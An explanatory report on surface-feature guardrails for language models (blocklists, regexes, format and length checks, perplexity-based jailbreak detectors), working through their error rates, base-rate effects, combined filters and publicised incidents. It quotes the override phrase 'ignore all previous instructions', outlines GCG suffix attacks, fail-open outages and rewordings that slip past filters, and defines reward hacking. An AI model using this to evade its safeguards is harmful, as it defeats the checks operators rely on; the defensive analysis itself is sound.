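# Keyword, Format and Length Filters as AI Guardrails: Error Rates and Selection Effects

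## What are format and length heuristics, and where are they used?

Format and length heuristics are fixed rules that accept or reject a text based on surface features (its words, character patterns, structure or length). Developers use them as one kind of guardrail for language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A guardrail is a check outside the model that can block, change, log or send back an input or output without altering the model itself.

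Some guardrails need much more computation than others. A learned classifier is a model that developers have trained or prompted to judge whether a text belongs to a category, such as "threat", and it has to run once for every text. A heuristic is a fixed rule about surface features that needs little or no such computation and always returns the same verdict on the same text. Cloudera's *Content filters in Guardrails*, part of the manual for a commercial AI platform, describes the company's rule-based filters as quick and deterministic, with no call to a language model.

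A simple rule almost always measures a proxy, a feature that is easy to measure and stands in for something hard to measure, such as harm, quality or correctness. For example, a filter might look for the letters "kill" in order to catch violent content. The filter works when the proxy and the target occur together, and it errs when one occurs without the other.

### Four rules on one text

Suppose a company runs its IT help desk on a language model, and a second program reads the model's answers and displays them. A user asks about a stuck printer. The model returns this line, which is harmless and, for the sake of the example, correct:

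```
{"answer": "To kill the frozen print job, restart the printer and quote ticket 482-91-7730."}
```

A blocklist is a list of words or phrases that trigger the filter. If "kill" is on the list, the program blocks any answer that contains it, using the word as a proxy for violence. Exact matching of whole words lets "killing" through because it is a different word from "kill", while fuzzy matching also catches near spellings.

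A regular expression, or regex, is a pattern that a string either matches or does not. The regex `\d{3}-\d{2}-\d{4}` matches three digits, a hyphen, two digits, a hyphen and four digits, which is the format of a US Social Security number. NVIDIA's *Regular Expression Detection Integration*, part of the manual for its NeMo Guardrails library, offers this pattern for detecting such numbers. The ticket number in the example has the same format, so the filter wrongly reports a leaked Social Security number. A regex can also match words. In NVIDIA's example, `\bpassword\b`, where `\b` marks the edge of a word, matches "password" but not "passwords" or "mypassword".

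A format validator is a program that accepts an output only if it has a required structure. Here the structure is JSON, a notation that labels pieces of data with quotation marks and braces so that other software can read them. The printer answer is valid JSON, so it passes. Valid JSON is a good proxy for whether the next program can use the output. But the validator doesn't check the advice itself, so it would also pass an answer that told the user to rinse the printer under a tap.

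A length threshold sets a minimum or maximum number of characters, words or tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes). The thirteen-word answer would fail a minimum of twenty words, which a developer might set to filter out lazy answers, but pass a maximum of fifty, set to prevent rambling. The word count doesn't show that thirteen words are enough for this question.

NVIDIA illustrates its pattern with "My SSN is 123-45-6789", a favorable example because it is exactly the kind of text the pattern is meant to catch. On such text, the rule works with almost no downside.

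### Where the rules act, and what follows a hit

Rules that check user input run before the model does. Adobe's *Guardrails*, documentation for its ColdFusion web platform that the company updated in May 2026, lists length limits among the uses of such checks, which also run before the system looks up documents. The bluntest response to a match is to refuse the request. In a worked example from Microsoft, a prompt triggers a blocklist labelled "pizza", and the service returns an error advising the user to modify the prompt and retry. That advice is sensible for someone whose question was wrongly blocked, but it is equally useful to someone looking for a wording that gets past the filter.

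Redaction is gentler than blocking. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing arm, sells a set of checks called Bedrock Guardrails, which can either block a text that contains personal data or mask the data and let the rest through. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces new capabilities to safely build generative AI applications* (2025), customers can now choose either mode for prompts and for responses. A masked email address becomes the label `{EMAIL}`. But according to AWS's *Remove PII from conversations by using sensitive information filters* (PII is personally identifiable information), the filter skips whatever the model passes to an outside tool, so an address sent to a file-writing tool stays readable. If the customer has turned on logging, the logs also keep the original prompt.

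Filters on model output run after the model has generated text, and they have more ways to respond. Microsoft's service cuts the answer off when a match occurs and still reports the request as a success, with a note that a blocklist entry matched. NVIDIA's library replaces the answer with "I'm sorry, I can't respond to that" and stops. Other tools request a new answer. LLPhant's *Guardrails*, the manual page of a PHP library, gives an example in which the model's first reply is broken JSON, the library repeats the request, and the second reply is valid. The number of attempts needed depends on the pass rate, which is the probability that an output from the model satisfies the check.

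Guardrails AI, the company behind an open-source library of the same name, gives the fullest list of ways to handle text that fails a check in *OnFail Actions*. In its example, a model outputs "damn you!" and fails a filter for toxic words. The developer can have the library ask the model again with the error message attached, return nothing, raise an error in the surrounding program, or return the text unchanged and record the failure. The library can also delete the offending word, which leaves "you!", a response that passes the check but is useless.

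Many systems also fetch documents for the model to draw on, and rules can run there too. When a retrieved passage matches one of its patterns, NVIDIA's library drops the passage and the model answers from whatever remains. Developers can join several of these checkpoints into a single layer. Kocoń, Piasecki and colleagues (2025), in *PLLuM*, describe a family of Polish language models with a module called Guard, through which every request passes on its way in and every response on its way out. Their safeguards combine hand-written filters with learned classifiers. (They call Guard a "transparent proxy", in the networking sense of a relay for traffic, which has nothing to do with a proxy as a stand-in.)

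Training data is the third place where developers use these filters. In *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, the proceedings of a meeting of AI researchers and engineers, François, Péran and colleagues (2025) note that developers filter content in training data or in model outputs. They count this among the narrow interventions that fit easily into existing development practice but that they consider poorly equipped for many wider safety problems. A developer who builds a training set from web pages can run a blocklist or a length threshold over each page and delete every page that triggers it. These deletions are much harder to notice than refusals because no user sees an error message or complains about a missing page. The main concern here is the selection effect, the difference between the texts that survive a filter and the texts that entered it. If a minimum length removes short pages,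 and short pages are mostly poems and recipes, the model is trained on fewer poems and recipes, whether or not the developer intended this.

The fourth place is the reward in reinforcement learning, where a model produces answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. For mathematics or code, the grader is often a verifier, a rule or model that decides whether an answer is correct. A format rule in this role might give zero to any answer that doesn't state its final result on a marked last line, however good the reasoning. In the other three places the rule sorts existing texts, but here the model changes in response to the rule and can drift towards answers that satisfy it without doing the task. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning a high reward by exploiting flaws in how the reward is measured.

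A bad rule that filters inputs or outputs spoils only the replies it affects, and an operator can quickly remove it. But if the rule has shaped the training data or the reward, its effects remain in the model even after the rule is removed.

### The rules in current products

The large cloud providers still document word and pattern filters as standard parts of their guardrail products, alongside filters that use machine learning.

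AWS's *Remove a specific list of words and phrases from conversations* describes a ready-made list of profanities, which the company keeps updating, and a custom list of up to 10,000 entries of at most three words each. Matching is exact. AWS's *GuardrailWordPolicy* (2026), a reference page dated 12 January 2026, gives the same limit of 10,000. Customers can block a match or only have it reported, and AWS suggests using the custom list for competitors' names as well as offensive language. A separate filter accepts custom regexes of up to 500 characters but does not support lookaround, which makes a match depend on the neighbouring text. A help desk therefore could not write a regex that matches nine digits in a given format unless the word "ticket" comes before them, which is the exception that the printer answer needs. AWS says it uses a learned model for its built-in personal-data detector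 because the same string of digits may be an encryption key or a user ID, depending on the surrounding text.

Microsoft states that its AI classifiers suffice for most content moderation and that blocklists are for terms specific to a customer's use. In its instructions for the September 2024 version of the Content Safety interface, the sample blocklist contains "bleed" and "blood", and the sample text is a threat to beat somebody until they bleed. A customer can have the analysis stop at the first blocklist hit, in which case the classifiers never run. Blocklists are also quick to update. New entries usually take effect within five minutes, so an operator who learns of a new slur or a leaked code name can block it quickly without retraining. In Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building AI applications, customers can apply custom lists, regexes and a prebuilt English profanity list to both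 input and output.

Red Hat's September 2026 tutorial, *Developing LLM guardrail configs locally with NeMo Guardrails*, uses NVIDIA's open-source library. Its first guardrail is a single regex that searches the user's prompt for "ignore all previous instructions", a four-word phrase too long for AWS's word list. The regex is meant to catch prompt injection, an attempt to insert text that the model will treat as a command. Red Hat rightly calls the configuration trivial, since it would miss "disregard what you were told earlier". NVIDIA's *Jailbreak Protection* describes a heuristic that is related to the length threshold but takes more computation. It divides a prompt's length by its perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts the text.

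Guardrails AI's *The Guardrails Hub* is a catalogue of 65 ready-made checks. It includes a word list, a regex matcher, a JSON validator and a test for text in capitals, as well as detectors that are themselves language models. The length check is a simple threshold test. In the example in Guardrails AI's *Valid Length* (2024), which allows three to six characters, "hello" passes and "hello world!" fails. A failure is only recorded unless the developer specifies a stronger response.

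Manuals are good evidence that vendors offer these rules, but much weaker evidence of how many customers turn them on. They also don't show how often the rules are wrong, and measuring that requires defining some terms.

### Counting a filter's mistakes

Take an invented filter that handles 1,000 messages, of which 50 are really unacceptable by the operator's own standard.

| | Filter blocks | Filter lets through | Total |
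|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable messages | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Acceptable messages | 60 | 890 | 950 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

A false positive is acceptable text that the filter blocks (here, 60 items). A false negative is unacceptable text that the filter lets through (here, 10 items). Precision is the share of flagged items that are unacceptable, here 40 of 100, or 40%. Recall is the share of unacceptable items that the filter flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. The base rate is the share of all traffic that is unacceptable, here 50 of 1,000, or 5%.

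The false positive rate, which causes a lot of confusion, is the share of acceptable messages that the filter blocks. Here it is 60 of 950, or about 6%, even though 60% of the messages the filter blocks are acceptable. Both figures come from the same table, so a vendor can quote whichever looks better.

Research on answer verifiers uses "positive" in the opposite sense. For a guardrail, a positive is a text that it flags as bad, while for a verifier it is an answer that it accepts as correct. If a crude verifier rejects a model's answer of "0.5" because the reference solution is "1/2", papers on verifiers call the mistake a false negative. In guardrail terms it is a false positive, because the check has blocked an acceptable text. Precision and recall also change. Read as a guardrail's results, the table gives a precision of 40% and a recall of 80%. Read as a verifier's results, it gives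 a precision of 890 out of 900, or 99%, and a recall of 890 out of 950, or 94%.

Below, we use "false positive" and "false negative" in their guardrail senses. When a source reverses the two terms, we use "wrongly blocked" and "wrongly passed" instead.

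## What do a filter's error rates mean in real traffic?

Recall is the share of unacceptable texts that a filter flags, and the false positive rate is the share of acceptable texts that it flags. How many of the filter's hits are correct also depends on how common unacceptable texts are, and in real traffic they are usually very rare. The manual for NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails library provides a useful example because it gives error rates for two rules against jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to make a model produce something it would normally refuse.

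### Two rules built on perplexity

Both rules rely on perplexity. To compute it, a language model goes through the text token by token and assigns each token a probability, given the tokens before it. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative logarithm of those probabilities:

```
perplexity = exp( -(1/N) × sum of log p(token | earlier tokens) )
```

If the model gives each token in a text a probability of 1/20, the text's perplexity is 20, equivalent to a choice among 20 equally likely tokens each time. Perplexity is low for plain English prose and very high for random characters. NVIDIA computes it with GPT-2 Large, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019.

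The first rule divides a prompt's length by its perplexity and flags any result above 89.79, so it tends to flag long, fluent text. A prompt with length 3,000 and perplexity 20 scores 150 and is flagged, while gibberish of the same length with a perplexity of 3,000 scores 1 and passes. Higher perplexity lowers the score, even though NVIDIA says jailbreaks typically have higher perplexity. The rule probably catches jailbreaks because many hand-written ones are long role-play scenarios in good English. But a pasted contract is also long and fluent, and the highest-scoring prompt in NVIDIA's data, at 3,418.62, isn't a jailbreak. The rule catches 31.19% of jailbreaks and has a false positive rate of 7.44%.

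The second rule measures perplexity at the start and end of any prompt longer than 20 words, and flags the prompt if either value exceeds 1,845.65. It is meant to catch GCG (greedy coordinate gradient) attacks, in which a program searches for a string that makes the model comply with a request when added to it. These strings usually look like gibberish. The rule catches 49 of 50 GCG prompts, with a false positive rate of 0.04%.

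### From error rates to precision

Let b be the base rate, r the recall and f the false positive rate. Out of N prompts, b × N are jailbreaks, and the filter flags r × b × N of them. The other (1 − b) × N prompts are harmless, and the filter flags f × (1 − b) × N of those. Precision is the first group of flags divided by all flags, and N cancels out:

```
precision = (r × b) / (r × b + f × (1 - b))
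```

For 100,000 prompts, NVIDIA's rates give the following results.

| Rule | Base rate | Jailbreaks caught | Harmless prompts blocked | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length per perplexity | 1% | 312 of 1,000 | 7,366 of 99,000 | 4% |
| Length per perplexity | 0.1% | 31 of 100 | 7,433 of 99,900 | 0.4% |
| Prefix and suffix | 1% | 980 of 1,000 | 40 of 99,000 | 96% |
| Prefix and suffix | 0.1% | 98 of 100 | 40 of 99,900 | 71% |

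The gap between the rules comes from r/f, the factor by which a hit multiplies the odds that a prompt is a jailbreak. This factor is about 4.2 for the length rule and 2,450 for the prefix-and-suffix rule. At a base rate of 1%, the odds start at 1 to 99, and a hit on the length rule raises them only to about 1 to 24. Jailbreaks would have to make up about 19% of traffic for half of the length rule's hits to be jailbreaks.

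Few operators know their base rate. Galinkin and Sablotny (2024), in *Improved Large Language Model Jailbreak Detection via Pretrained Embeddings*, count 226 labelled jailbreaks among the 10,164 real user prompts in ToxicChat, or 2.2%, and think the true number is slightly lower. A company's help desk presumably has a lower rate. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) sensibly recommends reporting precision over a range of plausible base rates. It also notes that an operator can raise the effective base rate by checking only high-value decisions, such as large bank transfers.

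Learned classifiers follow the same arithmetic. Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, tested a prompt-injection detector that did very well on its ordinary test set. Its precision falls from 89% when one prompt in ten is an attack to 7% when one in a thousand is. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, studied programs that check records of AI agents' actions for signs of hijacking. One had an AUROC of 0.879, which is the probability that it scores a random attack above a random harmless case (chance is 0.5). With attacks in 2% of sessions, its precision was 7.6%, or about twelve false alerts for every true one.

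Precision also depends on the kind of harmless traffic. For the same detector at the same attack rate, it was 11.7% when all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 3.9% when all of them were difficult cases. A false positive rate is therefore an average over a particular mix of harmless texts, and an operator's mix may be quite different.

### How well do NVIDIA's rates hold up?

NVIDIA set both thresholds on the same data that produced the rates. For the prefix-and-suffix rule, it set the threshold at the second-lowest perplexity among 50 GCG prompts. That choice guarantees the result of 49 out of 50, whatever the 50 values are. The figure is still a rough guide to new attacks from the same generator, each of which would have a 49-in-51 chance (about 96%) of scoring above the threshold.

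Attackers can also use other methods, which is a bigger problem. If only one jailbreak in ten is a GCG string and the rule misses the rest, it catches about 10% of jailbreaks. If jailbreaks make up 1% of traffic, GCG strings make up only 0.1%, so the rule's precision is 71%, the same as the table gives for a base rate of 0.1%.

The choice of threshold can also make the false positive rate look too low. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) notes that choosing a threshold on the same harmless texts used for evaluation favours the detector, since operators have to choose one in advance in a real deployment. NVIDIA avoided this bias by deriving its thresholds from the scores of attacks, but its false positive rates still come from one mix of harmless prompts, including 1,000 from Dolly, a curated set of instructions.

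In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) set a perplexity filter to block 5% of Dolly prompts. On two collections of real user prompts, it blocked between 12% and 17% of the harmless ones. Their filter isn't identical to NVIDIA's, and NVIDIA's harmless set also contains some ToxicChat prompts, so NVIDIA's rates may shift less. If the prefix-and-suffix rule's false positive rate tripled to 0.12%, its precision at a base rate of 0.1% would fall from 71% to 45%.

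Tehabsim and colleagues reset the perplexity filter's threshold on real prompts. The filter then caught every example of one suffix attack in three of its four versions, but it caught only 12% to 25% of prompts on average across twelve families of attack. The low average is expected because the filter detects gibberish, and many jailbreaks are in ordinary English.

*Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (Zizzo, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from IBM, reports even less favourable results. It used GPT-2 to score whole prompts and set the threshold at the highest perplexity in AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests. On the main test set, the filter had a recall of 9.1% and a precision of 15.3%. Malicious prompts made up 16.2% of that set, so blocking prompts at random would have done slightly better. On a second group of datasets, recall was 0.3%, about one malicious prompt out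 of 376, and the reported accuracy implies that the filter blocked around 15% of the harmless prompts. These results concern one threshold and don't refute NVIDIA's figures for GCG, but they are a strong reason not to treat perplexity as a general test for jailbreaks.

Labelling errors, however, may have inflated the length rule's measured false positive rate of 7.44%. When NVIDIA's staff inspected the false positives, they found a number of mislabelled examples and many "system-like" prompts, the sort of long instructions a developer writes to set up an assistant. Even halving the rate would raise precision at a 1% base rate only to about 8%.

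NVIDIA intends both rules for English only and warns of significantly more false positives on other languages and on code. For the prefix-and-suffix rule, this is probably because GPT-2 was trained mostly on English and predicts other text badly. A user who pastes an error log below a question puts unpredictable text where the rule measures it.

### Delay and outages

Developers often choose fixed rules because they need little computation, but NVIDIA's jailbreak detection heuristics run a language model on every prompt. NVIDIA timed them on ten prompts of 5 to 2,048 tokens. The check averaged 2,057 milliseconds on a CPU and 115 on a GPU when it ran on a separate server, which NVIDIA recommends for production. Running it inside the main program took 3,227 and 157 milliseconds. The model runs on the CPU by default, according to NVIDIA's code reference page *nemoguardrails.library.jailbreak_detection.heuristics.checks*.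 A regex usually takes well under a millisecond on the same prompt.

NVIDIA's own learned classifier may well be faster than the perplexity rules. *nemoguard-jailbreak-detect* describes it as a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) that works on an embedding (a list of numbers representing the text's meaning). In NVIDIA's *Measuring the Effectiveness and Performance of AI Guardrails in Generative AI Applications*, adding jailbreak detection to a chatbot that already had content moderation raised the average response time from 1.29 to 1.36 seconds. That 0.07-second increase is less than the time the perplexity rules take on a GPU, although the hardware and prompts differed.

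Prompting a large language model to judge the text can be slower still. OpenAI's *Jailbreak Detection* reports median times for three 2025 models: 1.5 seconds with gpt-4.1-mini (the default), 3.0 seconds with gpt-4.1 and 7.4 seconds with gpt-5. The default model's median is still shorter than the average for NVIDIA's perplexity rules on a CPU, so readers can't infer much about a filter's speed from the word "heuristic" on its product page. *No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025) found a similar spread among open-source guardrails, whose average times ranged from 0.04 to 3.7 seconds.

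The accuracy figures for these checks come from different test sets, so they don't amount to a ranking.

| Check | Recall | False positive rate | Test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length per perplexity | 31% | 7.4% | Mixed jailbreaks and harmless prompts |
| Prefix and suffix | 98% | 0.04% | 50 GCG prompts, harmless prompts as above |
| NVIDIA's trained detector | 96% | 0.42% | JailbreakHub |
| NVIDIA's trained detector | 78% | 0.92% | Test split of its own data |
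| NVIDIA's trained detector | 19% | 0.24% | ToxicChat |
| gpt-4.1-mini as judge | 90% | about 3% | Multi-turn jailbreaks, synthetic harmless chats |

The same trained detector's recall ranges from 19% to 96% across the three test sets. The model card gives only the JailbreakHub result, which is the most favorable of the three. It is also the least independent, because Galinkin and Sablotny took much of their training data from a jailbreak collection by the research group behind JailbreakHub. Their paper shows that false positives vary proportionally even more for PromptGuard, a detector from Meta, which wrongly blocked 2% of harmless prompts in ToxicChat and 51% in JailbreakHub.

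OpenAI tested gpt-4.1-mini on a sample in which half the conversations were jailbreaks. Its precision was 96.8% at 90% recall, which implies a false positive rate of about 3%. If only 1% of conversations were jailbreaks, the same error rates would give a precision of only 23%. The larger gpt-4.1 caught all the jailbreaks at a false positive rate of 1%, which would give a precision of about 50% at the same 1% base rate.

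None of these rates applies when the filter is down. NVIDIA's jailbreak check fails open, which means it allows the request if the detector times out, returns an error or can't be reached. The library logs the failure but sends no error to the calling program, so the operator may not notice. If a detector with 98% recall is down for one hour a day, its average recall is still about 94%, but its recall during that hour is zero, and an attacker who keeps retrying the same prompt will eventually get through. The opposite choice, failing closed, would block every harmless request during an outage. NVIDIA advises operators to monitor the detector and pair it with checks that don't call an external service. A blocklist inside the main program would qualify.

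### What happens when filters are combined

Operators who run several filters usually let any one of them block a request. If each of n filters has a false positive rate f and their errors are independent, a harmless request passes all of them with probability (1 − f)^n. For five filters at 10% each, this is 0.9^5, or 59%, so the system blocks 41% of harmless requests. Recall also rises, since five independent filters that each catch half of all attacks would together catch 97%.

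When filters run together, the weakest one can cause most of the false positives. With NVIDIA's two rules, the length rule causes almost all of them, and the combined false positive rate is about 7.5%. If every jailbreak were a GCG string and the base rate were 1%, the prefix-and-suffix rule alone would have a precision of 96%. Adding the length rule would cut precision to about 12% while catching hardly any more attacks. An operator who sees only the combined block rate could easily blame the wrong rule.

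Published tests often omit how many harmless requests the filters block. NVIDIA ran 215 in-house conversations through versions of a chatbot with progressively more guardrails. It reports that detection of policy violations rose from 75% with no guardrails to 99% with three, but gives no separate figure for blocked harmless requests.

The alternative is to block only when both filters flag an input. If their errors are independent, their recalls multiply, and so do their false positive rates. For two filters that each have 80% recall and a 10% false positive rate, requiring agreement lowers the false positive rate to 1% and, at a base rate of 1%, raises precision from 7% to 39%. But recall drops to 64%, because an attack gets through if either filter misses it.

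Confirmation also saves time, since the second filter runs only on what the first one flags, which is 10.7% of traffic in this example. If the second filter is a model that takes 1.5 seconds, it adds an average delay of about 0.16 seconds, though a user whose request is flagged still waits the full 1.5. Developers also use this arrangement outside live guardrails. The *Deep Ignorance* project uses it to filter training data, and hybrid verifiers use a model to recheck answers that a rule rejects.

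All these results assume that one filter's mistakes carry no information about another's. In practice, two filters may share a training set, a vocabulary or a blind spot. The phi coefficient (φ) measures the correlation between two yes-or-no outcomes, with 0 for no correlation and 1 for complete agreement. If two filters err with probabilities p and q, the chance that both err on the same text is:

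```
p × q + φ × sqrt( p × (1 - p) × q × (1 - q) )
```

For the same two filters, with 80% recall and a 10% false positive rate each, correlation changes both arrangements.

| Correlation of errors | Either can block: recall | Either can block: false positives | Both must agree: recall | Both must agree: false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| φ = 0 | 96% | 19% | 64% | 1% |
| φ = 0.30 | 91% | 16% | 69% | 4% |
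| φ = 0.75 | 84% | 12% | 76% | 8% |
| φ = 1 | 80% | 10% | 80% | 10% |

When either filter can block a request, correlated errors mean that fewer harmless requests are blocked, but they also remove much of the protection the second filter would add. When both filters must agree, correlated errors reduce the loss of recall, but the second filter clears fewer of the first one's false positives. With an error correlation of φ = 0.30 and a base rate of 1%, the precision of hits confirmed by both filters is 16%, compared with 39% if their errors were independent. At φ = 1, the second filter adds nothing in either arrangement.

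The two middle rows use values from a real system. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) describes an earlier experiment with seven layers of defence against jailbreaks, in which failures were positively correlated in all fifteen measurable pairs of layers (φ between 0.30 and 0.75). Nearly all of the correlation disappeared when the researchers compared attacks of similar difficulty. Differences in difficulty can produce such a correlation even between filters with nothing in common. Suppose half of all attacks are easy and no filter misses them, while each filter independently misses 40% of the hard ones. Each filter then misses 20% of attacks overall, but any two filters both miss 8%, twice the 4% expected if their failures were independent across all attacks.

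Shared parts are another possible cause. In the stack studied by *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), all seven defences surround the same target model, and the paper leaves open how this affects their failures. Buying from different vendors doesn't guarantee diversity either. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested three detectors from two vendors on planted instructions that redirect a model's behaviour. The detectors missed 69%, 69% and 97% of these attacks. All three would miss 46% of the attacks if their misses were independent, and 69% if the misses overlapped completely.

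False positives can overlap for similar reasons. Shire and Kim collected 1,472 harmless prompts on security-related topics. A keyword-and-regex rule flagged 23% of them, and three trained detectors flagged between 38% and 47%. If these are largely the same prompts, using a trained detector to confirm the rule's hits would remove few of its false positives. To find out, an operator has to run both filters on the same traffic and count the errors they share, which isn't possible in a system that stops at the first hit.

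## How often do keyword blocklists block harmless text or miss harmful text?

Shire and Kim's keyword-and-regex rule flagged 23% of their harmless prompts on security topics. Part of an error rate like this comes from how the filter matches words, which an operator can adjust. The rest comes from treating a word as evidence of what somebody means, which adjusting the matching can't fix.

### How matching works

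A blocklist filter usually starts by normalizing the text, for instance by changing capitals to lower case. It may then split the text into words before searching for each entry on the list. A substring rule searches the unsplit text, so the entry "kill" also matches "skills". A whole-word rule counts a match only if it begins and ends at a word boundary, such as a space or a comma. Three versions of the rule handle the entry "kill" as follows.

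| Text | Substring, any case | Whole word, any case | Whole word, lower case only |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I will KILL him" | Blocks | Blocks | Passes |
| "I'm killing him tonight" | Blocks | Passes | Passes |
| "I will k1ll him" | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| "List my skills on a CV" | Blocks | Passes | Passes |
| "Kill the print job, then kill the driver" | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks |

Only the substring rule stops the second threat, but it also blocks the request for help with a CV. An operator can keep the whole-word rule and add "killing", "killed" and "k1ll" as separate entries, which is one reason lists grow so long. Ignoring case usually helps, but some words differ only in capitalization, so an entry for "AIDS" also matches "hearing aids".

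Blocklists make further errors in other languages. An English list of violent words that includes "die" would block a large share of German sentences, because "die" is German for "the". In Finnish or Turkish, a noun can take dozens of endings, and a whole-word rule misses every form that isn't on the list. Written Chinese has no spaces between words, so a filter has to search for substrings or first run a program that estimates where the words are. A substring rule with the entry 台独 ("Taiwan independence") blocks 一台独立服务器 ("a standalone server"), where 台 ends one word and 独 begins the next.

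### What a matched word shows

Even an exact match with a blocklisted word is often weak evidence that a text is harmful. Someone who asks how to report a man who called her a slur is mentioning the slur, not using it. Many words also have several meanings, as "kill" does in computing, and many people share a name, so a blocked name can match the wrong person. Blocklists also miss harmful text. "I know which school your daughter walks to" can be a frightening threat, but it contains no word that anyone could sensibly put on a list.

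A blocklist match is stronger evidence of harm when the ratio r/f from the previous section is higher. Here, r is the share of harmful texts that contain the word, and f is the share of harmless texts that do. The ratio is probably very high for a rare slur and quite low for "kill". It also varies with the audience, so "kill" is weaker evidence of harm on an IT help desk than in a chat between strangers.

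### Three rules that users discovered

In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT ended any conversation involving the name "David Mayer". 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* reported the same behavior for two law professors, Jonathan Zittrain and Jonathan Turley. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) added Brian Hood, David Faber and Guido Scorza. The filter seems to have checked the model's output, because asking ChatGPT to read "reyam divad" from right to left also ended the conversation, and only the answer would have contained the name.

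OpenAI told *The Guardian* that one of its tools had "mistakenly flagged" the name David Mayer, and it lifted that block. It did not answer Ars Technica's questions about the names. The outlet inferred, plausibly, that OpenAI had hard-coded them after complaints about false statements. Hood, an Australian mayor, had threatened to sue because ChatGPT falsely said he had gone to prison for bribery, and in April 2023 OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements. Turley had complained publicly about an invented harassment claim, but he told 404 Media that he had filed no lawsuit and that the company had never contacted him. Mark Walters's name triggered no error, even though he had sued OpenAI for defamation.

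If the purpose was to stop false claims about particular people, blocking a full name is imprecise, because it also stops true claims and claims about everyone else with that name. Ars Technica gives the example of a teacher who wants help sorting a class list that includes a David Mayer. The rule also let outsiders interrupt ChatGPT. Riley Goodside, an engineer at Scale AI, put the name in faint type inside an image of an equation, and the session stopped when the model read it. The names had no effect in OpenAI's developer interface, so any false claims there would have gone through.

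The second rule cost users money. In April 2026, Anthropic stopped covering outside agent tools such as OpenClaw under its flat-rate Claude subscriptions. Users of those tools had to pay through Anthropic's developer interface or a pay-as-you-go system called "extra usage", according to Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026). Anthropic therefore needed a way to tell outside tools from Claude Code, its own coding assistant.

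*When Your Coding Agent's String-Matcher Becomes a Billing Decision*, a blog post by Arthur, describes issue 53262, which a user called sasha-id filed on Claude Code's GitHub page on 25 April. Claude Code had charged the user $200.98 for extra usage while the dashboard showed 86% of the weekly allowance unspent. The user tested commit messages, the short descriptions that programmers attach to saved changes, and narrowed the cause to the string "HERMES.md". Messages containing "hermes.md" or "HERMES.txt" caused no charge, and neither did a file named HERMES.md. In Arthur's version of the test, the request fails with an error about having run out of extra usage, which doesn't identify the real cause.

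Anthropic's support first refused compensation. Then Thariq, a member of the Claude Code team who posts on Hacker News as trq_, called the problem a bug and promised everyone affected a full refund, plus credits equal to a month's subscription. A commenter in that thread quotes what appears to be the team's explanation, a bug in "3rd party harness detection" and in how Claude Code copies a project's state into the model's instructions. A harness is the software that runs a model as an agent. Other commenters point out that Hermes is an agent tool similar to OpenClaw, which would explain the choice of string.

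Anthropic has not published the rule. The user's tests strongly suggest a case-sensitive string match, but outsiders can't tell whether that was the whole check or part of a larger one. Arthur also relays reports of a second trigger, "OpenClaw", but several people could not reproduce it.

The third rule, also in Claude Code, blocks nothing. On 31 March 2026 Anthropic accidentally leaked about 512,000 lines of the program's code, and developers found a regex that searches prompts for profanity, insults and phrases such as "this sucks". According to Scientific American's *WTF, Anthropic's Claude Code keeps track of every time you swear*, the program appears to log that the user was negative. Alex Kim, an independent developer, concluded from the leaked code that the signal does not change the model's responses and only shows whether frustration rises or falls between releases. Anthropic did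 not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

A crude rule is reasonable for that purpose. If the regex wrongly counts "this sucks the data out of the old table" as a complaint, it will do so at about the same rate in every release, so the trend will still be visible. The error would matter much more if Anthropic used the log to judge individual users.

None of these cases gives an error rate. We can't calculate a false positive rate because the reports don't include the number of harmless conversations or commits that passed the same checks. People notice a chatbot that refuses to say a name much sooner than they notice harmful text that a filter missed, so public incidents provide almost no evidence about false negatives.

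### China's keyword libraries and its test for overblocking

Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard (GB/T 45654-2025) that took effect on 1 November 2025, requires providers of public generative AI services to check user input with keywords, classification models "and other means". Providers must also announce how many illegal or "unhealthy" inputs will trigger measures such as suspension. If a provider counts keyword hits as such inputs, a user who keeps asking harmless questions about a sensitive subject could lose access. For models that run on a user's own device, the standard calls for a security module that reviews output using technologies such as keyword libraries, and for regular updates whenever the device is online.

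An appendix to the standard, labeled as reference material, recommends a library of at least 10,000 keywords, updated at least once a week. It sets minimums of 200 keywords for each of eight risks, including subversion, separatism and pornography, and 100 for each of nine kinds of discrimination. Those minimums total 2,500, so the provider decides how to allocate the other 7,500.

A list that long could easily block ordinary questions, and the appendix includes a test that can detect this. The test uses two banks of at least 500 questions each, one of questions the model must refuse and one of questions it must not refuse. The second bank covers subjects where a keyword filter is likely to make mistakes, such as China's political system, beliefs, ethnic groups, history, "heroic martyrs", gender, age and health. An assessor draws at least 300 questions from each bank. To pass, the model must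 refuse at least 95% of the first sample and no more than 5% of the second.

Every refusal in the second sample is a false positive, so the refusal rate measures overblocking. With 300 questions, a model fails if it refuses 16 or more. If a service relied on its keyword library alone and one harmless question in ten contained a listed word, it would refuse about 30 questions and fail. The provider could delete entries until the service passed, but the service would then answer more of the questions in the first bank. A provider can't pass both tests by making its list longer or shorter unless the listed words separate the two banks almost perfectly.

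Because the test samples only 300 questions, a model that would refuse 7% of all such questions still passes about one time in ten. Whoever writes the question bank also controls its difficulty. A more serious problem is that the pass marks refer to the model's own refusals. Elsewhere, the standard defines model-generated content as the model's output before any other processing. If the assessor tests the bare model, the result omits everything blocked by a keyword filter in front of the model. The standard's English translators, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, also consider it unclear how far the authorities can enforce the stricter measures.

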